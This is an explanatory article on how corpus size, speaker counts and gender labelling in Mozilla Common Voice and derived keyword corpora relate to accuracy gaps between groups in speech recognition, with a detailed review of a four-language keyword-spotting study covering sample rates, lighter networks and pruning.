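# How the amount of training speech and the mix of speakers affect accuracy gaps between groups in multilingual speech recognition

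## Speech corpora, recognition tasks and measures of group gaps

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts spoken language into a full written transcript. Dictation software, automatic captions and voice assistants all depend on it. A recogniser learns from recordings of people speaking, and its accuracy differs between languages and accents, and often between women and men who speak the same language. One common explanation for these differences, or group gaps, is that there may be too few recordings in one language, or too many from the same few speakers.

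### Corpora, training and splits

A speech corpus is a collection of recordings, each paired with the words spoken in it. Each recording, called an utterance or clip, is of one person saying a sentence or a single word. Many corpora also include information about the speakers. Mozilla Common Voice, a large crowd-sourced corpus in many languages, lets volunteers state their age, gender and accent but doesn't require it (*Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, 2026). Where such labels are missing, someone has to add them before anyone can measure a gap between groups. For *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers label every clip in Google Speech Commands, a corpus of 104,541 spoken English words, as male or female.

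During training, the model produces an output for each clip, and a loss function measures the mismatch between that output and the correct label. The training program adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the average loss. In the basic procedure, every clip counts equally. If 95 clips in 100 come from one group, errors on the other five have little effect on the average, so the model can reach a low loss while still doing badly on them. This is the basic reason to expect accuracy gaps to follow the make-up of a corpus, though how closely they do has to be measured.

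Many developers now start with a pre-trained model, which has already been trained on a large general body of data, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set chosen for the task. The smaller set can strongly affect which speech the model recognizes well. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested Wav2Vec2-large, a model fine-tuned on 960 hours of audiobook readings from the LibriSpeech corpus. It made fewer than 2 errors per 100 words on LibriSpeech's own test recordings, but about 32 per 100 on Fair-Speech, a corpus of people in the United States recorded on mobile devices. The speakers and recording conditions in LibriSpeech were not very representative of those in Fair-Speech.

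Developers divide a corpus into parts called splits. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the validation set for tuning, such as choosing between model sizes or deciding when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps, because a model can score well on clips it has memorised and still fail on new ones. Google Speech Commands puts 85% of its clips in training, 10% in validation and 5% in test. Women supply 29% of the test clips, or roughly 1,500. That is about 43 clips for each of the corpus's 35 words, so any figure for women on a single word has considerable statistical uncertainty. When splits are speaker-disjoint, no person appears in more than one of them, so the test measures accuracy on new voices.

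### Keyword spotting and full transcription

Keyword spotting is the detection of a few fixed words in audio, such as a smart speaker's wake word, usually by a small model running on the device itself. Hutiri and colleagues describe how the device samples the microphone signal, typically 8,000 or 16,000 times a second, and cuts it into short overlapping frames, which last 20 to 40 milliseconds in their experiments. The software then computes the energy in each frequency band of each frame. Together, the frames form a two-dimensional array, which a neural network classifies as one of the keywords. The whole system has to run within the memory and battery limits of a device as small as an earphone or a pendant.

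ASR outputs a string of words of any length rather than an item from a closed list. The system has to determine where each word starts and which of several similar-sounding words is most likely. The systems that Ginjala and colleagues compared do this in different ways. Wav2Vec2 maps stretches of audio directly to letters. OpenAI's Whisper builds the transcript piece by piece with a decoder that learned language patterns from the transcripts of 680,000 hours of speech. More recent systems feed the audio into a large language model already trained on text.

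A component that predicts likely wording well can repair an unclear word, but it can also invent text. For one Indian-accented clip about a man who was not always popular with his colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 produced "the 1st day of the 1st day of" in a loop. A keyword spotter can fail in fewer ways. It can miss the word, confuse it with another, or detect it when nobody said it.

### Word error rate and the Matthews coefficient

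The usual score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript, so lower is better. If someone says "please call my sister right now" and the system writes "please please call my mister now", it has inserted one word, substituted one and deleted one, so the WER is 3/6, or 50%. Because insertions count, the WER can exceed 100% when a model gets stuck repeating words.

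WER depends partly on how transcripts are prepared before scoring. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) describes a public ranking of recognisers that uses WER as a main metric. The ranking's software first strips punctuation and capitals and converts spellings to American ones, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026). Without that step, a British "colour" could count as an error. WER also gives every word the same weight. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, report two models with WERs near 10% on the same workplace recordings. One preserved 87.31% of the critical values, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other 78.81%. Two groups of speakers with equal WER could also differ in how many of their critical values are preserved.

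Keyword spotting is a classification task for which plain accuracy can mislead. If one clip in 100 contains "help", a useless detector that never fires is still right 99% of the time. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between predicted and true labels over all predictions. A perfect model scores 1, chance gives 0, and a detector that never fires also scores 0 by convention. Hutiri and colleagues reported MCC after finding the same trends with four other metrics.

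### Measures of a group gap

For an experiment on keyword spotting in four languages, Hutiri and colleagues devised a measure they call reliability bias. Each group gets a score:

bias_i = ln(performance_i / performance_overall)

Here performance_i is the model's result on clips from group i, performance_overall is its result on the whole test set, and ln is the natural logarithm. Reliability bias is the sum of the absolute values of these scores over all groups. Suppose a model scores 0.80 for women, 0.88 for men and 0.84 overall. The women's score is ln(0.80/0.84), about −0.049, and the men's is ln(0.88/0.84), about +0.047, so the reliability bias is about 0.095.

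The logarithm makes "half as good as average" and "twice as good as average" equally far from zero. A value of zero means no gap, and there is no upper limit. All groups count equally, whatever their size. With two groups, one above the overall figure and one below it, the overall figure cancels out and the result is the logarithm of the better score divided by the worse, so ln(0.88/0.80) is also 0.095. Each additional group adds a term to the sum, so a value for seven ethnic groups is not comparable with a value for two genders.

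Simpler measures are more widely used. The absolute difference subtracts one group's error from another's. The relative difference divides that gap by the error of the better-served group. The worst-to-best ratio divides the highest group error by the lowest, so 1 means equal error. These measures can move in different directions when a model improves. The table treats the scores above as shares of words recognised correctly and compares them with those of a hypothetical successor.

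| Measure | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Error for women and men | 20% and 12% | 2% and 1% |
| Absolute difference | 8 points | 1 point |
| Relative difference | 67% | 100% |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| Reliability bias | 0.095 | 0.010 |

The newer model is far more accurate for both groups. The gap between them has almost disappeared when measured by the absolute difference or reliability bias, but it has grown when measured by the relative difference or the ratio.

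Absolute and relative gaps also move in opposite directions in real systems. On Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues measured a WER of 26.3% for white speakers and 41.6% for Black speakers with Wav2Vec2-large, and 2.8% and 8.5% with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which is built on a language model. The absolute difference is smaller with Qwen3-ASR (5.7 points, against 15.3), but the ratio is larger (3.0, against 1.6). Reliability bias for these two groups falls from about 0.23 to 0.06 when computed on 100 minus WER but rises from about 0.46 to 1.11 when computed on WER itself, so a reported value means little unless the underlying metric is given.

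Whether to use the absolute difference or the ratio depends on the question. The absolute difference is the number of extra errors per hundred words for the worse-served group, while the ratio shows how unevenly errors fall across groups. Neither is safe alone, because gap measures can look good when every group is badly served, as Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, a survey of more than 400 studies. When Ginjala and colleagues blanked out 30% of the audio in Fair-Speech clips, the worst-to-best ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine of their models because errors rose steeply for every group. They recommend publishing each group's WER alongside a relative measure, which seems the sensible minimum.

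### Gaps in recent systems

In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers in the United States and 19% for white speakers, according to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*. Overall error has since fallen substantially, but the gap has not closed. Ginjala and colleagues ran nine openly available models on about 43,000 clips from Common Voice and Fair-Speech. All Fair-Speech speakers read from the same set of prompts, so differences in vocabulary cannot explain the results. Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group with all nine models.

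The study tested whether language models trained mostly on standard written English would widen accuracy gaps between groups. They did not appear to do so for ethnicity. Granite-Speech-8B, which uses such a model as its decoder, had a worst-to-best ratio of 2.28 across ethnic groups, compared with 3.13 to 4.04 for three sizes of Whisper. But the systems also differ in their training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the decoder.

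The relative gap between accents followed a different pattern and was wider with the larger model. Overall word error rate (WER) on Common Voice fell from 16.6% with Whisper-small to 11.0% with Whisper-large-v3, but it rose from 17.6% to 19.0% for Indian-accented speakers, largely because the output included more invented words. The ratio of the highest accent-group WER to the lowest rose from 3.23 to 5.34.

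Gender results depended on the test corpus. On Common Voice, women's error was equal to or slightly above men's, and the ratio between them never exceeded 1.12. On Fair-Speech, men's error was higher with all nine models, by a factor of up to 2.42. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) advises caution about the Fair-Speech result because the gap is much larger than those in comparable studies.

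Scale alone has not reliably narrowed accent gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English. In each set, it compared a standard US or British accent with the variety that had the highest average WER. The gap averaged between 9 and 26 points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. These gaps are larger than a typical minority accent would show, because the comparison uses the worst variety, sometimes out of more than twenty. WER also sometimes rose sharply from one system to another. For English speakers with a Nkore accent, from Uganda, it was 65 points higher on one set of sentences with Meta's MMS, which was built to cover many more languages, than with a version of Whisper.

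Systems that answer aloud without producing a transcript for the user also have accuracy gaps between groups. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of spoken comprehension questions correctly for General American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. The gap is 5.7 percentage points, and the error rate is nearly twice as high for the Mandarin-accented voices.

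Developers often fail to look for such differences. Of 61 evaluations in the technical reports that Metzger and colleagues examined, only 12 considered accent diversity. The Open ASR Leaderboard, however, began publishing separate averages for American and non-American accents in May 2026 and added Egyptian and Nigerian English in November (Bezzam, 2026, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*).

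### What unequal accuracy costs users

In mild cases, a gap means that people have to repeat themselves or correct a transcript by hand. Lin and colleagues describe more serious cases. Automatically scored job interviews rely on transcripts that are less accurate for people speaking a second language. Medical dictation software makes more mistakes with accented speech, and dictation mistakes can include wrong drug names and doses. Voice assistants can recognize stuttered speech so poorly that people who stutter cannot use them.

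In keyword spotting, a miss leaves the user no text to correct. Hutiri and colleagues point to commercial devices that summon urgent help when the user calls out a phrase such as "call help". Someone who has fallen at home may have no other way to reach anyone. If such a device missed 2% of men's calls and 10% of women's, and men and women called equally often, it would detect 94% of calls overall, which could seem acceptable. Its reliability bias, computed on the share of calls detected, would be about 0.085, a little lower than the 0.095 of the earlier example, even though it would miss women's calls five times as often as men's.

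## How Common Voice and its keyword corpus come to have unequal counts

The number of recordings Common Voice has for a language and the share from women depend mainly on who volunteers. Mozilla began collecting English speech in July 2017 and opened the project to other languages in June 2018. Volunteers submit some of the sentences, and they make and check the recordings. Each of these steps can leave one language or group with far more usable speech than another.

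### From prompt to release

Before anyone can record in a new language, volunteers have to translate the website and gather sentences for people to read aloud. Each language gets its own sentences because translating a shared set would be too slow (Ardila, Branson and colleagues, *Common Voice*, 2019). For a language with more than 500,000 Wikipedia articles, software extracts the initial set of sentences from Wikipedia. Volunteers can submit more, and two out of three reviewers must approve each one. In 2019 a language needed 5,000 sentences before recording could begin. Mozilla has evidently relaxed that rule, since *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) has only 1,271 sentences for Nyungwe, a language of Mozambique.

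A volunteer reads a sentence aloud from the screen. Other volunteers then play the clip and vote on whether it matches the sentence. Two votes in favour make the clip valid, and two against make it invalid. Clips without enough votes at the time of a release go into a group called "other". Only valid clips can enter the official training, validation and test sets. The published files give the sentence, the votes and an anonymous speaker ID for every clip, plus the speaker's age, gender and accent if the speaker chose to state them.

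Mozilla Common Voice publishes a new version every three months. Version 24.0, from December 2025, had 38,932 hours of read speech in 289 languages (Mozilla Common Voice, *Release live*, 2025). About two thirds of it, 25,886 hours, had been validated by vote. Version 26.0, from June 2026, added 598 hours and datasets for Abaza, Khakas, Khmer and Afaan Oromo. Mozilla Common Voice estimated that about 25% of the recordings still needed validation.

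The backlog is much larger in some languages than in others. In Mozilla Common Voice 25.0, Spanish had 2,275 hours of recordings, of which only 593 were validated, while German had 1,486 hours, of which 1,389 were validated. Ranking the two languages by total hours would put Spanish first, although German had more than twice as much validated speech. Bengali was a more extreme case in version 17, from March 2024, with 54 of its 1,273 hours validated, compared with 123 of 157 for Welsh.

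### Hours and speakers by language

Mozilla publishes a datasheet for each Common Voice language. The table gives the counts in version 25.0, from March 2026, for English, German, French and Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda. The gender columns give shares of clips.

| Language | Clips | Hours | Speaker IDs | Women | Men | No gender given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,574,404 | 3,766 | 99,724 | 17.8% | 43.3% | 38.9% |
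| German | 1,015,951 | 1,486 | 20,466 | 8.2% | 57.9% | 33.9% |
| French | 864,728 | 1,210 | 21,003 | 10.7% | 56.8% | 32.4% |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,714,228 | 2,384 | 1,181 | 32.8% | 57.0% | 10.3% |

Kinyarwanda has almost twice as many hours of audio as French but about one eighteenth as many speakers. Speaker IDs average about two minutes of audio each in the English data and about two hours each in the Kinyarwanda data.

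Lau, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets*, found the same contrast in version 17. Kinyarwanda then had 2,384 hours from 1,131 speakers, an average of 2.11 hours each, while English had 92,325 speakers averaging 0.04 hours each. Over the next two years, Kinyarwanda gained 50 speaker IDs and almost no audio. Macedonian had 23 hours from 19 people. Korean and Marathi had 90 speakers each, but Marathi had five times as much audio. For Zulu, Northern Sotho and Haitian Creole, all the recordings in each language came from one speaker.

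One language can therefore have more hours of speech than another but fewer speakers. In version 25.0, Nyungwe had 9.27 hours from 5 speakers, and Afrikaans had 1.65 hours from 66, according to Mozilla Common Voice. The Nyungwe recordings would give a model more examples of the language's words, but in only five voices. The amount of speech per speaker also varies within a language. Among English clips with a stated accent, 267 Scottish speakers supplied 68,091 clips, or about 255 each, while speakers from India and South Asia supplied about 51 each.

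Hours of audio are also an imperfect measure of how much speech a dataset contains. Lau and colleagues found that the median clip was shorter than four seconds in 35 languages of Common Voice 17. In Taiwanese Southern Min, most prompts were isolated words or short phrases, and less than half of the audio was speech. The rest was largely silence while people operated their devices. Lau and colleagues suggest counting transcribed words instead, which seems sensible when comparing languages with very different prompts.

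Differences in how communities recruit people probably explain much of the pattern. *Creating Community Driven Datasets* (2023), a report by Mozilla and the German government's development agency, GIZ, concludes that mobilising a large community takes funding, and notes that the Kinyarwanda, Swahili and Luganda groups had defined specific roles. All three languages were among the five with the most audio per speaker in version 17. Three cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that an organised project can get many hours from each participant.

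Publicity can bring in new speakers quickly. *Pashto Common Voice* (Rahman and ur Rehman, 2026) describes a campaign for Pashto, which more than 60 million people speak, mostly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. In March 2024, the corpus had 9 Pashto speakers and 2 hours of speech. Three months later, after interviews with journalists from Voice of America's Pashto service, it had 971 speakers and 76 hours.

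In a later burst of growth, by contrast, Pashto's hours grew about 19-fold between September and December 2025, from 147 to 2,769, while its speakers grew less than fivefold, from 1,483 to 6,654. Pashto accounted for about 87% of the hours that the whole corpus gained between versions 23.0 and 24.0. In *From Scarcity to Scale*, Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash (2026) calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.941 for validated clips per speaker. The coefficient is 0 when everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 when one person contributes everything. A developer who saw only the new total of hours could easily overestimate how many different voices a Pashto model would learn from.

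### Cutting sentences into keywords

A keyword spotter has to learn from recordings of single words, and recording thousands of people saying each one is expensive. Mazumder, Chitlangia and colleagues avoided that cost in *Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus* by cutting words out of Common Voice sentences. Their corpus, published in 2021, has 23.4 million one-second clips of more than 340,000 keywords in 50 languages.

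The method depends on forced alignment, which estimates when each word in a recording starts and ends. The transcript is already known, so the software only has to fit a fixed sequence of words to the audio. Mazumder and colleagues used the Montreal Forced Aligner and represented each word by its letters. The program starts with no information about how the letters sound. It makes a rough estimate of the timing, uses that to estimate the sound of each letter, and then uses the estimated sounds to improve the timing. It repeats the last two steps many times.

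Another program then cuts out each word that has at least three characters (two in Chinese) and occurs at least five times in the language's validated clips. Each extracted clip keeps the name of the original recording, so a developer can look up the speaker ID and any stated gender.

Nobody chose how many clips each keyword would have. The expected number is roughly

clips = f × N

where f is the word's share of all the words in the sentences and N is the total number of words in the recordings. Suppose a word makes up one in every 10,000 words. A language with 5 million recorded words would yield about 500 clips of it, while one with 50,000 would yield about five, just enough to include it. In the smaller language, most words rarer than that would be missing altogether.

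Word frequency makes the counts in the keyword corpus less even than those in Google Speech Commands, for which people recorded each word separately. Google Speech Commands has between 3,745 and 4,044 clips of each of the words "left", "right", "down", "yes" and "off", while the keyword corpus has 3,402 of "yes" and 8,560 of "down". Mazumder and colleagues attribute such differences to word frequencies in natural speech, but the counts more directly reflect the written prompts. According to Mozilla Common Voice, 93% of the sentences in the current English text collection come from Wikipedia, whose wording differs from everyday speech. Prompts contributed by volunteers can also distort the counts. In version 17, Lau and colleagues found hundreds of Catalan and Chinese sentences that appeared to come from templates, such as a Catalan series meaning "I have never been to" one town after another.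 Any keyword corpus cut from those recordings would have extra clips of the repeated words.

Language size has an even larger effect. Mazumder and colleagues group languages by hours of keyword clips. The 12 languages with over 100 hours average 1,847,608 clips and 23,408 keywords, or about 79 clips per keyword. The 12 with between 10 and 100 hours have about 27 per keyword, and the 26 with less than 10 hours have about 19. These averages understate the disadvantage of small languages, because the five-clip minimum excludes their rarer words. English has 1,957 hours of keyword clips, while Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, has less than three minutes (0.04 hours).

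The median number of speakers also falls, from 4,023 for the largest group of languages to 258 for the middle group and 54 for the smallest. A difference in accuracy between an English and a Maltese keyword spotter therefore may not come from the number of clips alone, since the Maltese model would probably also have been trained on speech from far fewer people.

Some of the clips are wrong. Mazumder and colleagues used a neural network to rank clips by how unusual they sounded, then listened to samples for 75 keywords in English, Spanish and German. The error rate was about 1% among the most typical German clips and 29.6% among the least typical. Short words were the hardest to cut accurately. For "did", which has 14,353 clips, about a third of the sampled clips were wrong at both ends of the ranking. Developers can discard the most unusual clips, but Mazumder and colleagues warn that this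 might also remove some accents. Languages with fewer recordings may have more errors, because the aligner learns only from recordings in the language it is aligning.

Anyone reproducing these counts also has to work out which recordings to start from. The paper names Common Voice version 3, released in 2019, as the source. Ardila and colleagues reported that Kinyarwanda had about one hour of recordings from 32 people at that time. The keyword corpus has 422 hours of Kinyarwanda clips, so they must have come from a later version.

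### Missing gender labels

Most volunteers don't state their gender. In the English part of version 25.0, 78.1% of speaker IDs have no gender listed, but these speakers supplied only 38.9% of the clips. Speakers who stated their gender recorded an average of about 72 clips each, compared with 13 for the rest.

Rahman and ur Rehman report that 98% of Pashto speakers in Common Voice version 23.0 did not give their gender, and conclude that nobody can assess the gender balance. Jahani and colleagues report that 41.97% of Pashto clips in version 24.0 have no gender label. These two figures do not show that labelling improved rapidly, because one is a share of speakers and the other a share of clips, and the Pashto corpus grew from about 108,000 clips to 2.4 million between the two versions.

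In Pashto, 57.76% of all clips are labelled as spoken by women and 0.26% by men, so women account for more than 99% of the clips with either label. Jahani and colleagues listened blind to a random sample of 300 clips without a gender label, and many of the voices sounded male. They give no count and describe the result as illustrative, and a listener's impression can differ from how a speaker identifies. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that unlabelled speakers have the same gender balance as labelled ones.

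A safer approach is to calculate the lowest and highest possible shares. If none of the unlabelled Pashto clips came from women, women's share would be 57.8%, and if all of them did, it would be 99.7%. The same calculation for the languages in the table gives the following ranges:

| Language | Lowest possible share of clips from women | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 17.8% | 56.6% |
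| German | 8.2% | 42.1% |
| French | 10.7% | 43.1% |
| Kinyarwanda | 32.8% | 43.0% |

If the existing gender labels are correct, women recorded less than half of the German, French and Kinyarwanda clips, even if they recorded all the unlabelled ones. Too many English clips are unlabelled to tell whether the same is true for English. The range of possible shares for women is narrowest for Kinyarwanda because nearly 90% of its clips are labelled, even though it has by far the fewest speakers of the four languages.

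The keyword corpus inherits these gaps. Mazumder and colleagues describe its speakers as 60% male, 15% female and 25% unknown. Since so few Common Voice speakers state a gender, these figures are more likely to be shares of clips than of people. Developers can't ask the volunteers for the missing information, because Mozilla forbids users of the data from trying to identify speakers.

### Speaker IDs that do not match people

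A speaker ID doesn't always correspond to one person. Someone who records several times without logging in may get several IDs, which is why Mazumder and colleagues give 115,000 as an upper bound on the number of speakers in the keyword corpus. Several people also sometimes record under one ID, which could happen when a family or a school class shares a device.

The datasheets show signs of this second problem. For Kinyarwanda, Mozilla Common Voice lists 431 male and 308 female speakers, a total of 739, but counts only 654 speakers who declared a gender. So 85 IDs must appear in both rows. For each ID, either the volunteer changed their declared gender or different people used the account. The English, German and French datasheets have similar surpluses of 10% to 16% of the speakers who declared a gender.

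Speaker verification offers a more direct test, since it compares voices instead of labels. Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues (2026), in *TidyVoice*, used it to build a cleaner version of Common Voice. A neural network that had learned to tell voices apart, mainly from YouTube videos, turned each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two clips of the same person should have similar embeddings even when the words differ. The standard comparison is cosine similarity:

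similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings, a · b is their dot product, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

For each ID with recordings in only one language, the researchers chose one clip as a reference and compared the ID's other clips with it. They removed any clip that scored below 0.4, assuming it came from someone else. They do not report how many clips they removed this way. Their final single-language collection has about 5.6 million clips from 212,617 speakers in 81 languages.

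For IDs with recordings in more than one language, the researchers compared clips across languages, using a lower threshold of 0.2. They removed the whole ID if a significant number of pairs fell below it, which eliminated 433 of 4,907 IDs, or about 9%. This rate may not hold for Common Voice as a whole, because an account with several languages may be more likely than others to have several users.

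The test can also be wrong, especially in languages the network handles less well. A common measure of such mistakes is the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects the same share of matching pairs as it accepts of non-matching ones. With the original training on video speech, the rate was 29.51% for Odia, a language of eastern India, and 26.67% for Czech. After further training on the cleaned Common Voice data, it fell to 0.87% for Odia and 1.57% for Czech. But the researchers had cleaned that data using a network with only the original training, so in these two languages the cleaning may have missed some shared IDs or removed clips that belonged to the right person.

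If several people share an account, the average amount of audio per speaker comes out too high, so some of the two hours per Kinyarwanda speaker may come from more than one person. If one person has several IDs, their voice can end up in both training and test, even though the official splits keep each ID in only one part. The test would then overestimate how well the model handles new speakers.

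## Gender gaps in keyword spotting across four languages

Common Voice languages often differ in the number of clips, the number of speakers and the share of women all at once, which makes it hard to tell which of these affects a model's accuracy. Hutiri and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether ordinary engineering decisions, such as choosing a lighter network, widen the accuracy gap between women and men in small on-device models. They found that such decisions often do, but that the gap depended much more on the dataset. They suggested that the amount of data and the representation of speakers might explain some of the differences between datasets, although they had not set out to test this.

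### Datasets and models

Four of the study's five datasets came from a keyword corpus extracted from Common Voice, one each in English, German, French and Kinyarwanda. In each language, the researchers took the 35 most frequent words with more than three characters, skipping any word that began with the same three letters as one already on the list. The English words include "about", "people" and "school". The German words include "Hauptstadt" (capital city), probably because of prompts taken from Wikipedia.

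The researchers kept only clips whose speakers had stated that they were male or female, and then balanced the number of male and female clips for each word. If a word had 900 clips from women and 4,000 from men, they would keep all 900 from women and a random 900 from men. The gender with fewer clips therefore limited the size of the dataset. In German, men have recorded about seven times as many labelled clips as women in a recent Common Voice release, so the researchers probably had to discard most of the men's recordings. The procedure doesn't balance the number of speakers, so the women's half of a dataset may contain far fewer voices than the men's.

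The fifth dataset was Google Speech Commands, in which women supply about 30% of the clips. The researchers left the dataset itself unbalanced but put equal numbers of women's and men's clips in each batch, the small group of clips used to calculate one adjustment to the model's weights.

| Dataset | Total clips | Mean clips per keyword | Women's training clips | Men's training clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
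| English | 200,628 | 5,730 | 79,002 | 79,611 |
| Google Speech Commands (English) | 104,541 | 2,990 | about 26,700 | about 62,200 |
| German | 85,572 | 2,440 | 34,728 | 34,329 |
| French | 75,644 | 2,160 | 31,127 | 30,276 |
| Kinyarwanda | 53,608 | 1,530 | 20,713 | 21,786 |

The English keyword set has 3.7 times as many clips as the Kinyarwanda one. In all four sets from Common Voice, women supplied 48.7% to 50.7% of the training clips, though the validation and test sets were less even.

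Hutiri and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional neural network, which slide small filters over the array of frames and frequency bands to detect local patterns. The larger kind has two convolutional layers, and the lighter kind has one and needs less computation. They trained both kinds on audio sampled at 16 kHz (16,000 times a second) and at 8 kHz.

They also varied how the software prepares the audio, trying six different numbers of frequency bands, six ways of passing those bands to the network, four frame lengths, three spacings between frames and two ways of smoothing the edges of each frame. With two networks and two sample rates, this gives 2 × 2 × 6 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 3,456 combinations. They trained a model for each combination on each dataset, for a total of 17,280 models. The study therefore has a lot of evidence about engineering settings, but only five cases for questions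 about languages or amounts of data.

### Which gender had the higher scores

Models trained on the English, German and French keyword sets were more accurate for men. Those trained on Kinyarwanda were almost always more accurate for women, but were much less accurate overall than models for the other languages. The small differences in men's and women's shares of the training clips cannot explain this pattern, because women had slightly fewer clips than men in Kinyarwanda and slightly more in German and French.

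On Google Speech Commands, the direction of the gap depended on both the network and the input format. The larger network tended to favour men and the lighter one women. Some models received the energy in each frequency band directly, a format called a log Mel spectrogram. Others received Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which condense those energies into 10 to 14 numbers per frame. Among lighter networks at 8 kHz, models using log Mel spectrograms worked better for women, while those using MFCCs worked better for men.

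MFCCs usually gave higher accuracy, but their effect on the gender gap was inconsistent. In the lighter networks at 8 kHz, the typical gap was larger with MFCCs on both English datasets and on Kinyarwanda, but smaller on German and French.

Hutiri and colleagues used analysis of variance, which divides the variation in results among its possible sources. They measured the gap by reliability bias, calculated from each gender's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Based on the sums of squares they report, the dataset accounts for about 59% of the variation in reliability bias among the 17,280 models, the type of network for about 1%, and the sample rate for about 0.5%. About a third is unexplained. The type of network accounts for more of the variation in accuracy, about 13%, but the dataset still accounts for about 67%.

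"Dataset" here covers the language, the words, the number of clips, the speakers and the recording quality, so these percentages do not show that data quantity matters most. The researchers point out that Kinyarwanda probably contributes a large part of the effect, because its results differ so much from the rest.

The best models often had small gender gaps. On Google Speech Commands, the most accurate large network at 16 kHz had an MCC of 0.877 and a reliability bias of 0.012, meaning one gender's score was about 1.2% higher than the other's. The most accurate light network at 8 kHz had an MCC of 0.778 and a reliability bias of 0.041, a gap of about 4% between genders.

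Small models can also have almost no measurable gender gap. López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026), in *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, tested a detector of about 146,000 parameters for one Spanish wake phrase. Men supplied 58% of the training and validation clips. The detector's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.986 for men and 0.983 for women. The test set had only 20 women, and one or two more errors on their clips could produce a difference that small. Detecting one phrase is also easier than telling 35 words apart, so the result does not contradict the gaps in the four-language study.

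### Lower sample rates and lighter networks

A recording can only represent frequencies up to half its sample rate, so audio sampled at 8 kHz has nothing above 4 kHz, where consonants such as "s" and "f" have much of their energy. Some devices record at 8 kHz to save power or because their hardware is limited.

Models trained at 8 kHz were less accurate than those trained at 16 kHz on all five datasets. Their median reliability bias was also higher, except on Kinyarwanda, where it was lower. Lighter networks were also less accurate and tended to have a larger gap, though the effect on the gap was weaker than the effect on accuracy.

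Neither pattern always holds. For Google Speech Commands at 16 kHz, the most accurate light network had a reliability bias of 0.0007, compared with 0.012 for the most accurate large network. The effect of sample rate also differed between datasets, and these differences account for about 0.7% of the variation in reliability bias, while the average effect of sample rate accounts for about 0.5%.

Research on telephone audio suggests why a low sample rate might affect women's and men's speech differently. In *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio*, Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025) passed recordings of 630 American English speakers through several codecs, programs that compress audio for transmission. They used software to estimate how good the result would sound compared with the original. Traditional telephone codecs, which work at 8 kHz, reduced the quality of women's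 speech much more than men's. The difference between the average scores was 1.06 to 1.24 standard deviations, depending on the codec. With EnCodec, a newer codec based on a neural network, the difference was only about 0.18 standard deviations at 6 kilobits per second.

This result could help explain the Kinyarwanda exception. If audio at 8 kHz loses more of the information in women's voices, the lower rate should widen a gap that favours men and narrow one that favours women. That fits the results for all four keyword sets from Common Voice. But Altwlkany and colleagues measured sound quality rather than recognition accuracy, and codecs alter audio in ways other than limiting its frequencies. A direct test would compare how much women's and men's scores change when the same keyword model moves from 16 to 8 kHz.

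### Pruning the keyword models

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero so that the model needs less storage and can run faster. Hutiri and colleagues selected 169 of their models by accuracy, reliability bias or both, and pruned each in 72 ways, producing 12,168 pruned models. They varied the sparsity, which is the share of weights set to zero, from 20% to 90%, and used two schedules for removing weights, two intervals between removals and three learning rates. The learning rate controls how far the remaining weights can change at each training step during pruning.

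Up to a sparsity of 50%, the median change in both accuracy and reliability bias was close to zero. Above that, accuracy fell, reliability bias grew, and results varied more from model to model. The smallest learning rate, 0.00001, gave the worst results. At 90% sparsity with that rate, the median MCC fell by more than 0.5, to less than half its original level, and the median reliability bias rose by 0.18.

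A learning rate of 0.001 prevented much of the damage. So did removing many weights early and then slowing down, compared with keeping the sparsity fixed. The researchers suggest that the learning rate may affect whether a network learns patterns that favour one gender. A simpler possibility is that when the learning rate is very small, the remaining weights do not adjust enough to make up for the missing ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

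A rise of 0.18 is substantial. For a model with no gap before pruning and an MCC of about 0.35 afterwards, it would correspond to scores of roughly 0.38 for one gender and 0.32 for the other. However, reliability bias measures the difference relative to the scores, so part of such a rise can come from lower scores overall. For example, if a model scores 0.88 for men and 0.84 for women, and pruning lowers both scores by 0.50, the difference is still 0.04 but reliability bias rises from about 0.047 to 0.111. Reporting the two scores separately would show how much of the increase comes from unequal losses.

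Pruning widened the gap more in lighter networks and in models trained at 8 kHz, especially with small learning rates. These interactions matter because a developer building for a very small device may need pruning, a lighter network and 8 kHz audio all at once. At every level of sparsity, though, some models became more accurate and some had a smaller gap than before pruning.

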